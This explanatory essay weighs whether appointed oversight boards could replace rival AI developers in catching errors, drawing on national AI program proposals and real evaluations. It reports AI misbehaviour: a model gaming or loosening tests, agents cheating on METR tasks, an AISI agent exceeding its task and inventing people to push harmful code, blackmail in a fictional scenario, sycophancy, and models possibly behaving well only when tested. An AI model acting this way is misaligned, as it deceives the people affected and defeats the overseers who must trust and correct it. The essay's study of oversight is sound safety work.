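# Whether Appointed Oversight Bodies Can Replace Rival AI Developers as Checks on Error

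## Background: rival developers, a single program and the bodies that would oversee it

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few other private companies currently compete to build frontier AI, the most capable AI of its day. A consolidated program would end that competition by putting all frontier AI development in a country or an alliance under one government-led project.

Rival companies have reasons to examine each other's products and publicize each other's failures. Competition therefore works, to some degree, as an error check, meaning something outside a team that can find the team's mistakes and get them corrected. A single consolidated program would lose that check. The usual candidate to replace it is an appointed overseer, a body that a law or an official creates to check a program it does not run. It might be a safety board, an auditor, a verification office, or a red team, which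 attacks a system to expose its faults. It is hard to settle directly whether an appointed overseer could find and correct errors as well as rivals do, because no consolidated program exists to observe.

### Who has proposed consolidation

The official proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its annual report of November 19, 2024 made 32 recommendations. The top one, MeriTalk reported, was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commission defined as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. The model was the secret wartime effort that built the first nuclear bomb (The Washington Times, 2024). *An influential congressional commission is calling for a militarized race*, published the same day by a freelance journalist,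 called the evidence behind the recommendation "threadbare". The commission's wording also does not specify what would happen to the private labs. If the government program ran beside them, they could still check it as rivals. The program would be consolidated only if it absorbed them.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former AI lab employee, described the absorption in more detail in *IV. The Project* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought literal nationalization was possible but expected something smoother, perhaps a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and government, with a relationship to the Pentagon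 like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He presented this mainly as a forecast and secondarily as advice.

Aschenbrenner's reasons for a government project concern error as well as espionage. He argued that startups cannot protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from Chinese intelligence, and that no chief executive should command what he expects to be the most powerful weapon. He also thought rivalry could cause errors, because competing labs might hurry through the most dangerous period of development. A lab that stopped to work on safety would lose ground unless the others stopped too. Yet he was not confident that a government project would handle the hard decisions competently. He asked how its checks and balances would work and said that almost no one had tried to figure this out. He briefly suggested a role for Congress, Senate confirmation of key officials,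 and partnerships with allied countries, which might restrain the use of the technology.

Pooling would also speed up the work. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies AI trends, estimated that pooling computing resources alone would bring the scaling of AI forward by about a year. If that is right, overseers would have less time to check each model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considered a project under direct US government control and set out four priorities and seven safety features meant to reduce its risks.

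In 2026 the debate moved toward public ownership. Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*, described Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for the public to take a 50% stake in AI companies. Altman, who runs OpenAI, rejected the figure but liked the general idea, and President Trump spoke of a "partnership with the American public". Adam Thierer responded in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or public ownership, always with the same argument. That summer's proposals would have kept the companies separate, with the public as a shareholder.

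Calls made in the autumn went further. The journalist Spencer Ackerman argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that a handful of owners should not hold what he called a weapon of mass destruction. He also complained that because people outside the labs cannot see in, they cannot tell whether the companies are building something that could kill everyone or exaggerating to raise money. When readers took the column for a bailout plan, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing, and he proposed using the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over private industry. In December Sanders, who had already introduced a bill for public ownership, called AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"*.

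A government could nationalize AI development without consolidating it, and vice versa. It could own five AI companies and let them compete, so each would still have rivals, though their common owner might prefer that they keep quiet about each other's faults. It could also merge the five into one project under contract without owning any of them, which is close to what Aschenbrenner expected. For error checking, whether the companies are merged matters more than who owns them.

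### The position in December 2026

None of this has happened. On December 3, officials met representatives of six separate companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) about the voluntary safety accord the companies signed in September, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that reports to the president, coordinates federal work on AI, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

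The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is the existing program that people most often compare to the Manhattan Project, but it is a different kind of program. It applies AI to scientific research, and its consortium had around 70 organizations, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

Congress may act on AI in 2027, since Democrats won both houses in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) judged in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of any such effort was still unclear. The heads of the AI companies are asking for regulation of several developers. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that on November 30 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a government power to block training runs or releases. His plan assumes that the developers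 remain rivals.

### How rivals check each other

Rivalry between developers can help catch errors in three ways. First, companies train on different data and reward and test their models differently, so a fault that one company's tests miss may show up in a competitor's. Second, rivals criticize each other in public because they benefit from a competitor's embarrassment. Third, a company whose faults come out loses customers or reputation, so it has a reason to fix them and to look for them before anyone else does.

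The fullest treatment of this is in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. It says competition gives developers incentives to scrutinize each other's systems, publish safety research in order to look more responsible than their rivals, and develop safer products. With one project, fewer people would have both the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice. Forethought gives the example of a model that secretly serves a person or faction. A single project could probably install such a loyalty more easily, because fewer independent experts could discover it.

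This is an argument from incentives, and the note documents no error that a rival actually caught. Its writers call it rough and say competition makes products safer only if customers want safety and can tell the difference. Competition also pushes companies to neglect safety for speed, and the writers do not claim to know which effect would be stronger. They lean against centralization because it would concentrate power, so their conclusion is weak evidence about error checking.

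The rivals themselves have given testimony on the other side. Axios read their statements of late November 2026 as an admission that the companies do not trust themselves or each other to control what they are building in an unregulated race. Amodei made proposals of his own, and Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wanted labs to prove their safeguards before crossing the next threshold of capability. All three have an interest in the resulting rules. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large firms can afford and small ones cannot. Still, the developers know at first hand which errors their competitors can catch, and they are asking for an additional check.

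### Overseers that advise, inspect or approve

"Oversight" covers bodies with very different powers. An advisory body studies the program and makes recommendations, which the people in charge may ignore. The U.S.-China commission advises Congress in this way, and two years after it made an AGI program its top recommendation, no such program exists.

An inspecting body may look inside a developer and must report what it finds, but it relies on others to act on the report. External auditors and embedded evaluators are both inspectors. The six companies that met officials in December agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, CNA reported. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants audits to be compulsory for every frontier developer, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). An embedded evaluator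 is an outside tester who works inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff.

An approving body holds a veto, a legal power to stop a step such as a training run until the body agrees to it. Amodei's proposed power to block training or releases would be a veto of this kind. A government could get a similar power through a golden share, a special share that carries veto rights when public safety is at risk. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* mentions golden shares among current proposals. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, complains that the United States has no licensing of frontier AI, no independent testing before deployment and no legal authority to halt it. A body called a safety board could be any of these kinds.

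### Finding an error, correcting it, and the four conditions

The three kinds of overseer differ mainly in what happens after they find a problem. Axios also reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. If they are right, they have found a problem, but correcting it is up to their managers. Anthropic did delay the pre-training of its next model (the long first stage of training) by six weeks, but the company itself chose the length of the delay.

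An error check has to meet four conditions if it is to get from the flaw to the repair:

- Access: the checker can inspect whatever contains the flaw, which may be an unreleased model, its weights, its training data, its logs or its staff.
- Different blind spots: the checker's methods do not miss the same things as the methods of the team that made the mistake.
- Independence: the checker can report an unwelcome finding without losing its post, its budget or its access.
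- A way to stop the work: somebody can hold the next step until the team has dealt with the flaw.

A flaw is corrected only if all four conditions hold, so their probabilities multiply. If each condition holds nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones held, the flaw is corrected about two times in three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66). These figures are invented, but they illustrate how an overseer that looks respectable on each condition can still let many errors through.

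An invented case illustrates each condition. A consolidated program has trained a new model and plans to use it internally next month to write the software that will train the model's successor. During training, a bug in the automatic grader rewarded the model for loosening tests so that failing software would pass. The model still does this on jobs that run for days, but almost never on short ones. The team has not noticed because all its safety tests are short.

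The program has released nothing, so an overseer needs access to the unreleased model and the logs of long jobs. A rival company today likewise could not examine a model that its competitor kept in-house. Even with the logs, the task is getting harder. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told the Associated Press that oversight becomes more difficult as models become more powerful, and that it is harder to understand why they do what they do.

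Suppose the overseer has the model and the logs, but its staff are short of time, so they run the test suite that the program supplies with the model. The tests are short, and the model passes. The overseer and the program have both missed the flaw because they used the same method. This is a correlated error, so a second signature on the safety report adds no information. A tester who gave the model a three-day job and compared the tests before and after would have caught the flaw.

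Suppose an examiner writes a memo reporting that a model tampers with tests. The official who appoints her office's director and sets its budget wants the model running next month. The version of the memo that leaves the office instead recommends further study of the model's performance on extended tasks, so the program's leaders never learn what she saw, even though nobody has lied.

Even if the memo reaches the head of the program intact, the head can decide that the schedule matters more and start the model on the planned day. A body that can only advise or inspect can do nothing further. An overseer with a veto could hold the model back until the team had fixed the grader, retrained the model and let the examiner run her three-day job again. Only the program's own engineers can make that repair, so even a veto corrects the error indirectly, by making delay worse for the program than the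 repair.

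## The view that an appointed body can do the job

The United States runs its nuclear arsenal, a very dangerous program, without a domestic competitor to expose the government's mistakes. Aschenbrenner reasons from this example in *Situational Awareness*, and it is the usual starting point for the idea that law and official oversight could also restrain a single AI program.

### The argument from existing checks and balances

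Aschenbrenner points out that the American military could already seize power if it wanted to. The country restrains it, he says, through its constitution, its courts and the habits of its officials, including generals who refuse illegal orders, and "not through lots of private companies with their own nuclear arsenals". He calls this a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who trusted long-established institutions over new ones. In a line quoted in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, an essay about him, he says that "American checks and balances have held for over 200 years". By comparison, he thinks the AI labs' special governance structures failed their first test, and that the labs have so few internal controls that an employee could go rogue unnoticed.

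Most of this concerns the abuse of power, which is a different problem from technical error. A court can stop an official who gives an unlawful order, but it is unlikely to notice that an automatic grader has rewarded a model for the wrong behavior. Aschenbrenner does draw one lesson that applies to both problems, which is that an AI program should not be hidden from Congress and even the vice president, as the wartime atomic program was. The Senate confirmation he suggests would at least ensure that legislators know the program exists and who runs it.

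*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also argues for a national program but puts less trust in old institutions. It warns that traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this" concentration of power, and calls for new mechanisms, modeled on the nuclear chain of command, so that no one person or group could use the technology unchecked. The nuclear chain of command, however, governs who may use a weapon. Engineers determine whether the weapon works as its designers believe, and an AI program would need someone to do the same for its systems.

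### Hastings-Woodhouse's design

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse describes in detail who might do the job. The paper draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development, but asks how to make such a project less dangerous if the government goes ahead.

She puts a civilian board of technical experts at the top. Congress would create the board by statute and give it power mainly to approve or forbid training a large model at a new level of computing power and using a finished model inside the project for particular kinds of research. Members would have the same access to data centers, information and staff as on-site contractors. She borrows the appointment process from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, but the Department of Energy may reject that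 board's recommendations, while her board's decisions would be binding. The board would rule only on technical safety. Other officials would make strategic decisions, such as whether to negotiate with a foreign government after a pause, though she concedes that nobody can draw a clean line between safety and strategy.

The board would act at four kinds of checkpoint in the life of a model:

- Before pre-training, when the team has finished planning the run but has not started it.
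- After pre-training and before post-training, the stage that fits the raw model to particular tasks and adds safety features.
- Before internal deployment, when staff would start using the model for research or other work. The board could approve some uses and refuse others.
- Before any expansion of the model's permissions, such as access to more systems, data or computing power.

At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. The model could not move to the next step if the team failed to make the case, either because the model is unsafe or because nobody yet understands enough to show that it is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse takes the idea from industries such as nuclear power, where US regulators require reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less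 than once in 10,000 years. Her board would set comparable limits for AI. Each safety case would also have to include an emergency plan for dangers that appear only after staff begin to use the model.

Some recent evidence favors checks this early. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the finished model could not have caught July's Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside testers to have the same access as employees and does not discuss a board, but its reasoning applies equally to a board that acts before internal deployment.

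To pass a checkpoint, the team would need a supermajority of the board. A simple majority would be enough for decisions the board can easily reverse, such as approving a new testing method. Suppose, for illustration, that a board has five members and each misjudges a model 30% of the time, independently of the others. If approval takes three votes, an unsafe model gets through about 16% of the time. If it takes four, that falls to about 3%, but the board also holds back a safe model about 47% of the time, up from 16%. Members who have all read the same safety case will not err independently, so the real gain in safety would be smaller.

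Two separate teams would work below the board. An internal audit team would check whether the project follows its own safety rules and whether those rules work. Hastings-Woodhouse models it on a team at Anthropic that attacks the company's own alignment methods, and suggests that a special inspector general could lead it, because the government's ordinary auditors probably lack the technical knowledge. At every checkpoint, a risk-monitoring team would estimate the probability of each bad outcome of going ahead, including loss of control and catastrophic misuse, but would not decide which risks to accept. A 1983 National Research Council report on risk assessment in the federal government called for a clear conceptual distinction between estimating risks and managing them, but did not call for separate staff. Hastings-Woodhouse would separate the staff too, arguing that fear of foreign competitors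 could distort the estimates.

Both teams would receive reports from the engineers on a fixed schedule (she suggests quarterly), whenever "effective compute" rises by a set factor, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list that the project has drawn up in advance. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. When she wrote, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold rise and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold rise. She would set the level that triggers a report well below the level that triggers a pause, so that the board hears of a danger in time to act. For emergencies she would adapt CRITIC, a government channel for urgent warnings, which in its first year cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

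### The staff halt and the dissent process

The engineers who work with a model will often be the first to see that something is wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore let any member of the technical staff, however junior, trigger a halt to a training run if they suspected an extreme and imminent danger. They would need to reach only one designated contact with the authority to stop the run. Senior staff would take turns as the contact, and would have no dealings with the model while in that role, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk them out of stopping the run.

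Longer halts would need more senior approval. In her example, the engineer must send the compliance and risk-monitoring teams a written justification within the hour. If the threat looks credible, the board and a senior official in the executive branch are told within several more hours, and the board makes the final decision on whether to restart. Toyota similarly lets any production-line worker pull a cord to stop the line. A spy or saboteur could also call a halt. She accepts some of that risk and limits it by requiring senior approval for any halt of more than an hour. She also offers a weaker version in which staff can only request a halt and the compliance or risk team must answer quickly. That version would be safer against sabotage but slower, and she does not know how much time a real emergency would leave.

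For concerns that are serious but not urgent, she proposes a dissent process. Many agencies have a channel through which employees can register disagreement, but it often requires only that managers be told of the complaint. She wants a process that must resolve it, modeled on the one the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses for disputes among its own staff. A panel of three people with the right expertise, ideally from outside the complainant's chain of command, reviews the case, and the complainant can appeal. In the AI project, the panelists could come from the audit team. Because fear of retaliation has often kept employees from using existing channels, she would also let a surrogate argue the case so that the dissenter could stay anonymous. In a project with only a few hundred researchers, though, a detailed technical complaint might reveal its author no matter who presented it.

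### What the design leaves to inference

Hastings-Woodhouse proposed all of these arrangements herself. The claim that they could replace rival developers as a check on error is an inference from her proposal, since she compares her project with competing companies only on how competition affects safety thresholds.

The invented model from the previous section, which loosens software tests on jobs lasting several days, illustrates the inference. Before deploying it internally, its builders would have to convince the board that it was safe for the planned work. Because that work consists of long jobs, a competent board member would ask for results from long jobs. If no member did, an auditor assigned to find holes in the safety methods might. An engineer who noticed a loosened test in the logs could file a dissent. The halt would not suit this case, since a model that spoils software tests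 does not look like an imminent catastrophe. The board, the auditor and the engineer would each have a chance to find the flaw before the model did any damage, whereas a rival company would have had none.

All three chances depend on somebody in or close to the project thinking of long tasks. Rivals can discover such flaws without planning to, if one company happens to test its models on longer tasks. The design replaces this accidental variety with people whose job is to imagine what could go wrong. Hastings-Woodhouse gives each approach to safety research its own team, because nobody knows which will succeed, but she does not build similar variety into the audit.

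### One set of pause thresholds

Hastings-Woodhouse compares a government project with competing companies on only one point, and there she favors the project. Frontier companies publish safety frameworks that name the abilities at which they would stop, but rivalry weakens these promises. She cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which, as she read it in 2025, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A government project would have no domestic competitor, so it could adopt one set of pause thresholds and keep to it, and no developer could gain an advantage by having the weakest safeguards.

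The best argument that an appointed overseer might do better than rivals, as well as replace them, is that rivalry helps to find errors but penalizes the developer that stops to correct them, and a single program removes that penalty. It would also remove the added risk of disaster from each additional lab. But everything would then depend on one set of thresholds. If the project set them too high, there would be no competitor whose greater caution might lead people to question them.

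Foreign competition also remains. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that when tests are inconclusive, fear of an adversary could push the project to accept some risk of catastrophe. She notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed much of its haste on inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress. She proposes separating the staff who track foreign AI programs from the staff who build the models, so that the builders cannot encourage exaggerated reports to justify going faster.

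Aschenbrenner doubts that regulation by patient evaluation could cope with such a race. In Situational Awareness he imagines the project's leaders facing ambiguous safety measurements on their latest model. A three-month delay might settle the matter, but then they learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He compares the period to fighting a war and wants a chain of command serious enough to make the trade-off. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules the model would have to wait, because an ambiguous result does not amount to a safety case. So the two writers who come closest to this view want different things from oversight. Aschenbrenner would leave the judgment with the program's leaders, while Hastings-Woodhouse would give a technical overseer the means to correct them.

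Faster research would make her version harder to carry out. She calculates that if AI systems sped up the project's research thirtyfold, keeping pace could require at least thirty times as many hours of human review. She would therefore cap how much the project's own models may speed up its research.

### What appointed and invited testers already find

No board of this kind exists, but governments and companies already use outside testers, whose results give some idea of what an appointed body can find. The nearest thing to an appointed overseer with a record is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation that ran seven models through simulated networks 122 times. In 10 runs, an AI agent went beyond its task and acted against real people and organizations on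 the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

AISI could see this because the developers had let it test versions of the models that customers cannot buy, with safety filters switched off. A competitor using the public product would probably have missed it. The numbers are weak evidence of how often such behavior occurs, since most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. AISI also says it cannot be sure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

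The episode also shows an overseer making mistakes. AISI had misconfigured the instructions in some runs, so that the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the task within the rules. It had given the agents open internet access and had not reconsidered that choice fast enough as models improved. AISI had built no monitor to watch the evaluation as it ran, so the activity continued for three days before general security monitoring detected it on July 28. AISI stopped the runs within an hour, told the public a week later, and said that it intended to have METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, review the incident independently. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated October 1, reports that the institute had paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened its controls and could now resume most of the work. AISI's record of correction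 is respectable, but the pause meant about two months without the riskiest tests, and in a consolidated program with one testing body, nobody else might have been running them.

An appointed tester can also disagree with a developer about what a result means. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested. They differ on whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they could tell they were being tested. The second explanation would mean that the improvement is partly an illusion. People expect this kind of challenge from a competitor, but here it involved a government institute.

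METR has reported on the limits of its own measurements. METR (2026) tried in June to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. It caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. By cheating METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. The estimate then depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

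| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR declined to treat any of these figures as a robust measurement. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgment may well be right, but it rests partly on the developer's own numbers.

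METR also found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehavior was so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. A later model that misbehaved much less might do better against a simple pass mark yet be more worrying, since it might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that tests before release cannot settle whether such a model has improved or is hiding its misbehavior, and that an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out. Some evaluators have begun to get such access. This summer METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, each placed a researcher inside OpenAI and found several flaws in its system for monitoring agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed them, but the evaluators have not verified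 this. In November Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work within OpenAI for four months.

These results show that outsiders with good access can find serious problems that a developer's customers and competitors could not see. They are weaker evidence that an appointed board could do so in a consolidated program. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review its report, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The companies also gave these testers access while competing for customers and reputation. If part of their motive was to look more responsible than their rivals, as Forethought's argument about competition would suggest, a single program would lack that motive, and only a law could make it admit outside testers. No such law is likely soon, and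 Democrats who want binding rules face an "uphill battle" in the new Congress, according to the Associated Press.

### The weaknesses that the design admits

A board of experts requires some agreement on who the experts are, and Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that AI has much less of this than nuclear engineering. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. Familiarity with the concepts strongly predicted how much risk a person saw. She concludes that the government should choose members for their knowledge of catastrophic risk rather than their machine-learning publications. But if familiarity and worry go together, whoever writes the qualifications partly decides how the board will vote. A president who wanted a permissive board could appoint distinguished machine-learning researchers without breaking any rule about expertise.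 The pool of candidates would be small in any case, because the project itself may have hired many or most of the people who now work at the labs. She looks for the remaining candidates at organizations such as METR and Redwood, and at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The risk-monitoring team has a similar problem, because it must give probabilities and there is no established method for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. Experts and professional forecasters differ enormously in their estimates. She expects estimates of the next step to be more reliable than long-range forecasts, and hopes that the team's calibration will improve as models grow more powerful and evidence accumulates. Experience so far suggests, however, that the models may improve faster than the tests. AISI spent five months building a simulated network that it regarded as its hardest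 cyberattack test, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI described its findings as a floor on what the models can do, so a risk monitor would also need some idea of how much more they can do.

The most important weakness is that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, as Hastings-Woodhouse accepts. Developers cannot explain in enough detail why a model behaves as it does, and a model that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test. She still wants the project to hold to the standard, and acknowledges that pauses are likely to be necessary and that following her rules would delay AGI until the science catches up.

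A board that cannot tell whether a model is safe would stop it, which is a defensible response to ignorance, whereas competing companies in the same position have reasons to press on. For the most powerful models, however, the board would be useful less for finding particular errors than for refusing to go ahead without proof that there are none. If it held to that, it would spend much of its time blocking the program that Congress had created it to oversee, and the people running a program "dedicated to racing", in the words of the U.S.-China commission, would have little patience with it.

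## The view that only rivals can do the job

A president or Congress that sided with an impatient program could weaken its oversight board by changing the members, budget or powers. In Forethought's note on a single Western project, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson see this as the basic weakness of appointed checks. They accept that a centralized project could have checks and suggest some, such as limits on its legal powers and openness about its capabilities and risk analyses. But these would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so the people in charge could go back on them more easily.

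A company that ignores a better competitor loses customers whatever its executives decide, but a program that ignores its board faces consequences only if someone with power over the program sides with the board. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would concretely stop a centralized project from ignoring its checks once it had huge amounts of power, and say they have seen no plan that is nearly robust enough. Hastings-Woodhouse's board has binding votes and is more detailed than anything they discuss, but Congress could abolish it by the same process that created it.

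They also expect a single project to grow closer to the government. Officials will work closely with AI developers however many there are, but they have limited attention (there is only one president), so fewer projects means closer ties with each. This matters a great deal for an appointed overseer, because in a consolidated program the officials who appoint it would probably also be answerable for the program it criticizes. When several private companies build AI, a regulator can criticize one of them without embarrassing the government.

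Hadshar and Davidson worry mainly about abuse of power, but their point about who could expose malpractice applies to ordinary errors too. They do not claim that only rivals can do the job, however, and they think it is very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad. They say their tentative case against it might be wrong if the government cannot secure several projects against theft, if regulation fails to slow a race between companies, or if somebody designs a robust single project. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they note is lower than many people's estimates. A reader with a higher estimate has more reason to accept a single project if it would reduce that risk.

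They suspect that a well-run single project and well-regulated rivals would tend to occur together, since a government able to manage one could probably manage the other. If so, an appointed overseer would work best in the places that need consolidation least.

### Duplication as insurance

The political scientist Martin Landau made a more general case in 1969. He defended duplication in government as a safeguard, though reformers usually treat it as waste. Engineers use duplication the same way, so a car with two separate braking circuits can still stop when one fails.

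Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's own team misses a certain flaw half the time, and that four rivals who examine the model would each miss it half the time too. If their misses are independent, the flaw gets past all five only about 3% of the time, compared with half the time in a single program with no outside check. Correlated errors among the rivals would raise the 3%.

However, duplication helps only where one success is enough. A company that finds a flaw can warn everybody, but one careless company can cause a disaster that the others cannot undo. If each of five labs had a 2% chance of releasing something disastrous, the chance that at least one would do so would be nearly 10%. To be as safe as a single program with a 2% risk, the five labs would have to cut their individual risks to about 0.4% by checking each other. Someone could therefore accept everything Landau wrote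 about duplication and still prefer a single program.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more concerned with what happens after a flaw gets through. They argue that concentrating AI creates single points of failure. If every hospital used one program's model to check drug doses, an undiscovered error would reach all of them at once, and none could switch to another supplier while engineers repaired it. With several suppliers, a hospital could switch, and someone might first notice the error when two models disagreed. No appointed board can provide this protection, however good its members are. Having several suppliers helps most with errors that do limited damage and leave time for recovery. It would help little against a model that had escaped its developer's control.

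### Leaving for a competitor

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people disappointed by an organization can complain, which he called voice, or leave, which he called exit. An AI researcher who thinks her lab is ignoring a danger can now do both. If she leaves, she can keep working at the frontier in another lab or start her own, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI.

Being able to leave makes complaints more effective, because managers who ignore a valued researcher may lose her to a competitor. In a consolidated program she could still resign, but she could no longer build frontier AI anywhere in the country, and secrecy rules would probably limit what she could say about her reasons. Hastings-Woodhouse's dissent process would let her complain but wouldn't give her anywhere else to go. Leaving can also settle a technical dispute, because a new company can test an approach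 to safety that the researcher's old managers rejected. If the leaders of a consolidated program rejected it, nobody else could try it.

Leaving also has drawbacks. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, they gave it an informed critic but also added a competitor to the race. The people most worried about safety are often the first to go, so the lab they leave may become less careful. A choice of employers is also little use to someone who objects to all of them. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading labs of gambling with people's lives, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hirschman would have called Hubinger's statement voice, and Hubinger did not need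 a second lab to make it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

The best direct evidence of what rivals can find comes from June and early July 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. Both companies published their results on August 27. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) reports its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

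Both companies tested models that were already on the market, using the public interface that outside developers use. Each relaxed some of the safety filters around its models so the other could run its tests. Anthropic's researchers could not run tests that required reading a model's private reasoning, and they left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it did not work with their software.

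Anthropic relied mainly on an automated auditor, a version of Claude that played the user in invented situations and tried to draw out bad behavior. Another copy of Claude then scored the conversations, almost always blind to which company's model it was judging. The scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

Bowman and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would help simulated users with plainly dangerous requests, such as planning an attack on a sporting event, when the model's standing instructions encouraged cooperation. Usually a direct request was enough. Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more. All the models except o3 were sycophantic to some degree, agreeing too readily with the user. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially likely to respond to users who seemed to have delusions by first suggesting they seek help, then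 encouraging them after a few turns. Overall, Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well behaved as its own models.

OpenAI tested whether the Claude models followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted, resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), avoided inventing facts, and schemed against their users. These were some of the main numbers from both sides:

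| Test | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in a fictional scenario | Anthropic | o3 in 9% of runs, o4-mini in 1% |
| Needless refusals in extreme scenarios | Anthropic | o3 in about 4% of conversations, Sonnet 4 in under 1% |
| Keeping a password secret from the user | OpenAI | Perfect scores for Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 |
| Factual questions without web access | OpenAI | Claude models refused up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini refused far less and made more errors |
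| 13 scheming scenarios, 100 runs each | OpenAI | Almost no difference between the companies; o3 and Sonnet 4 did best |

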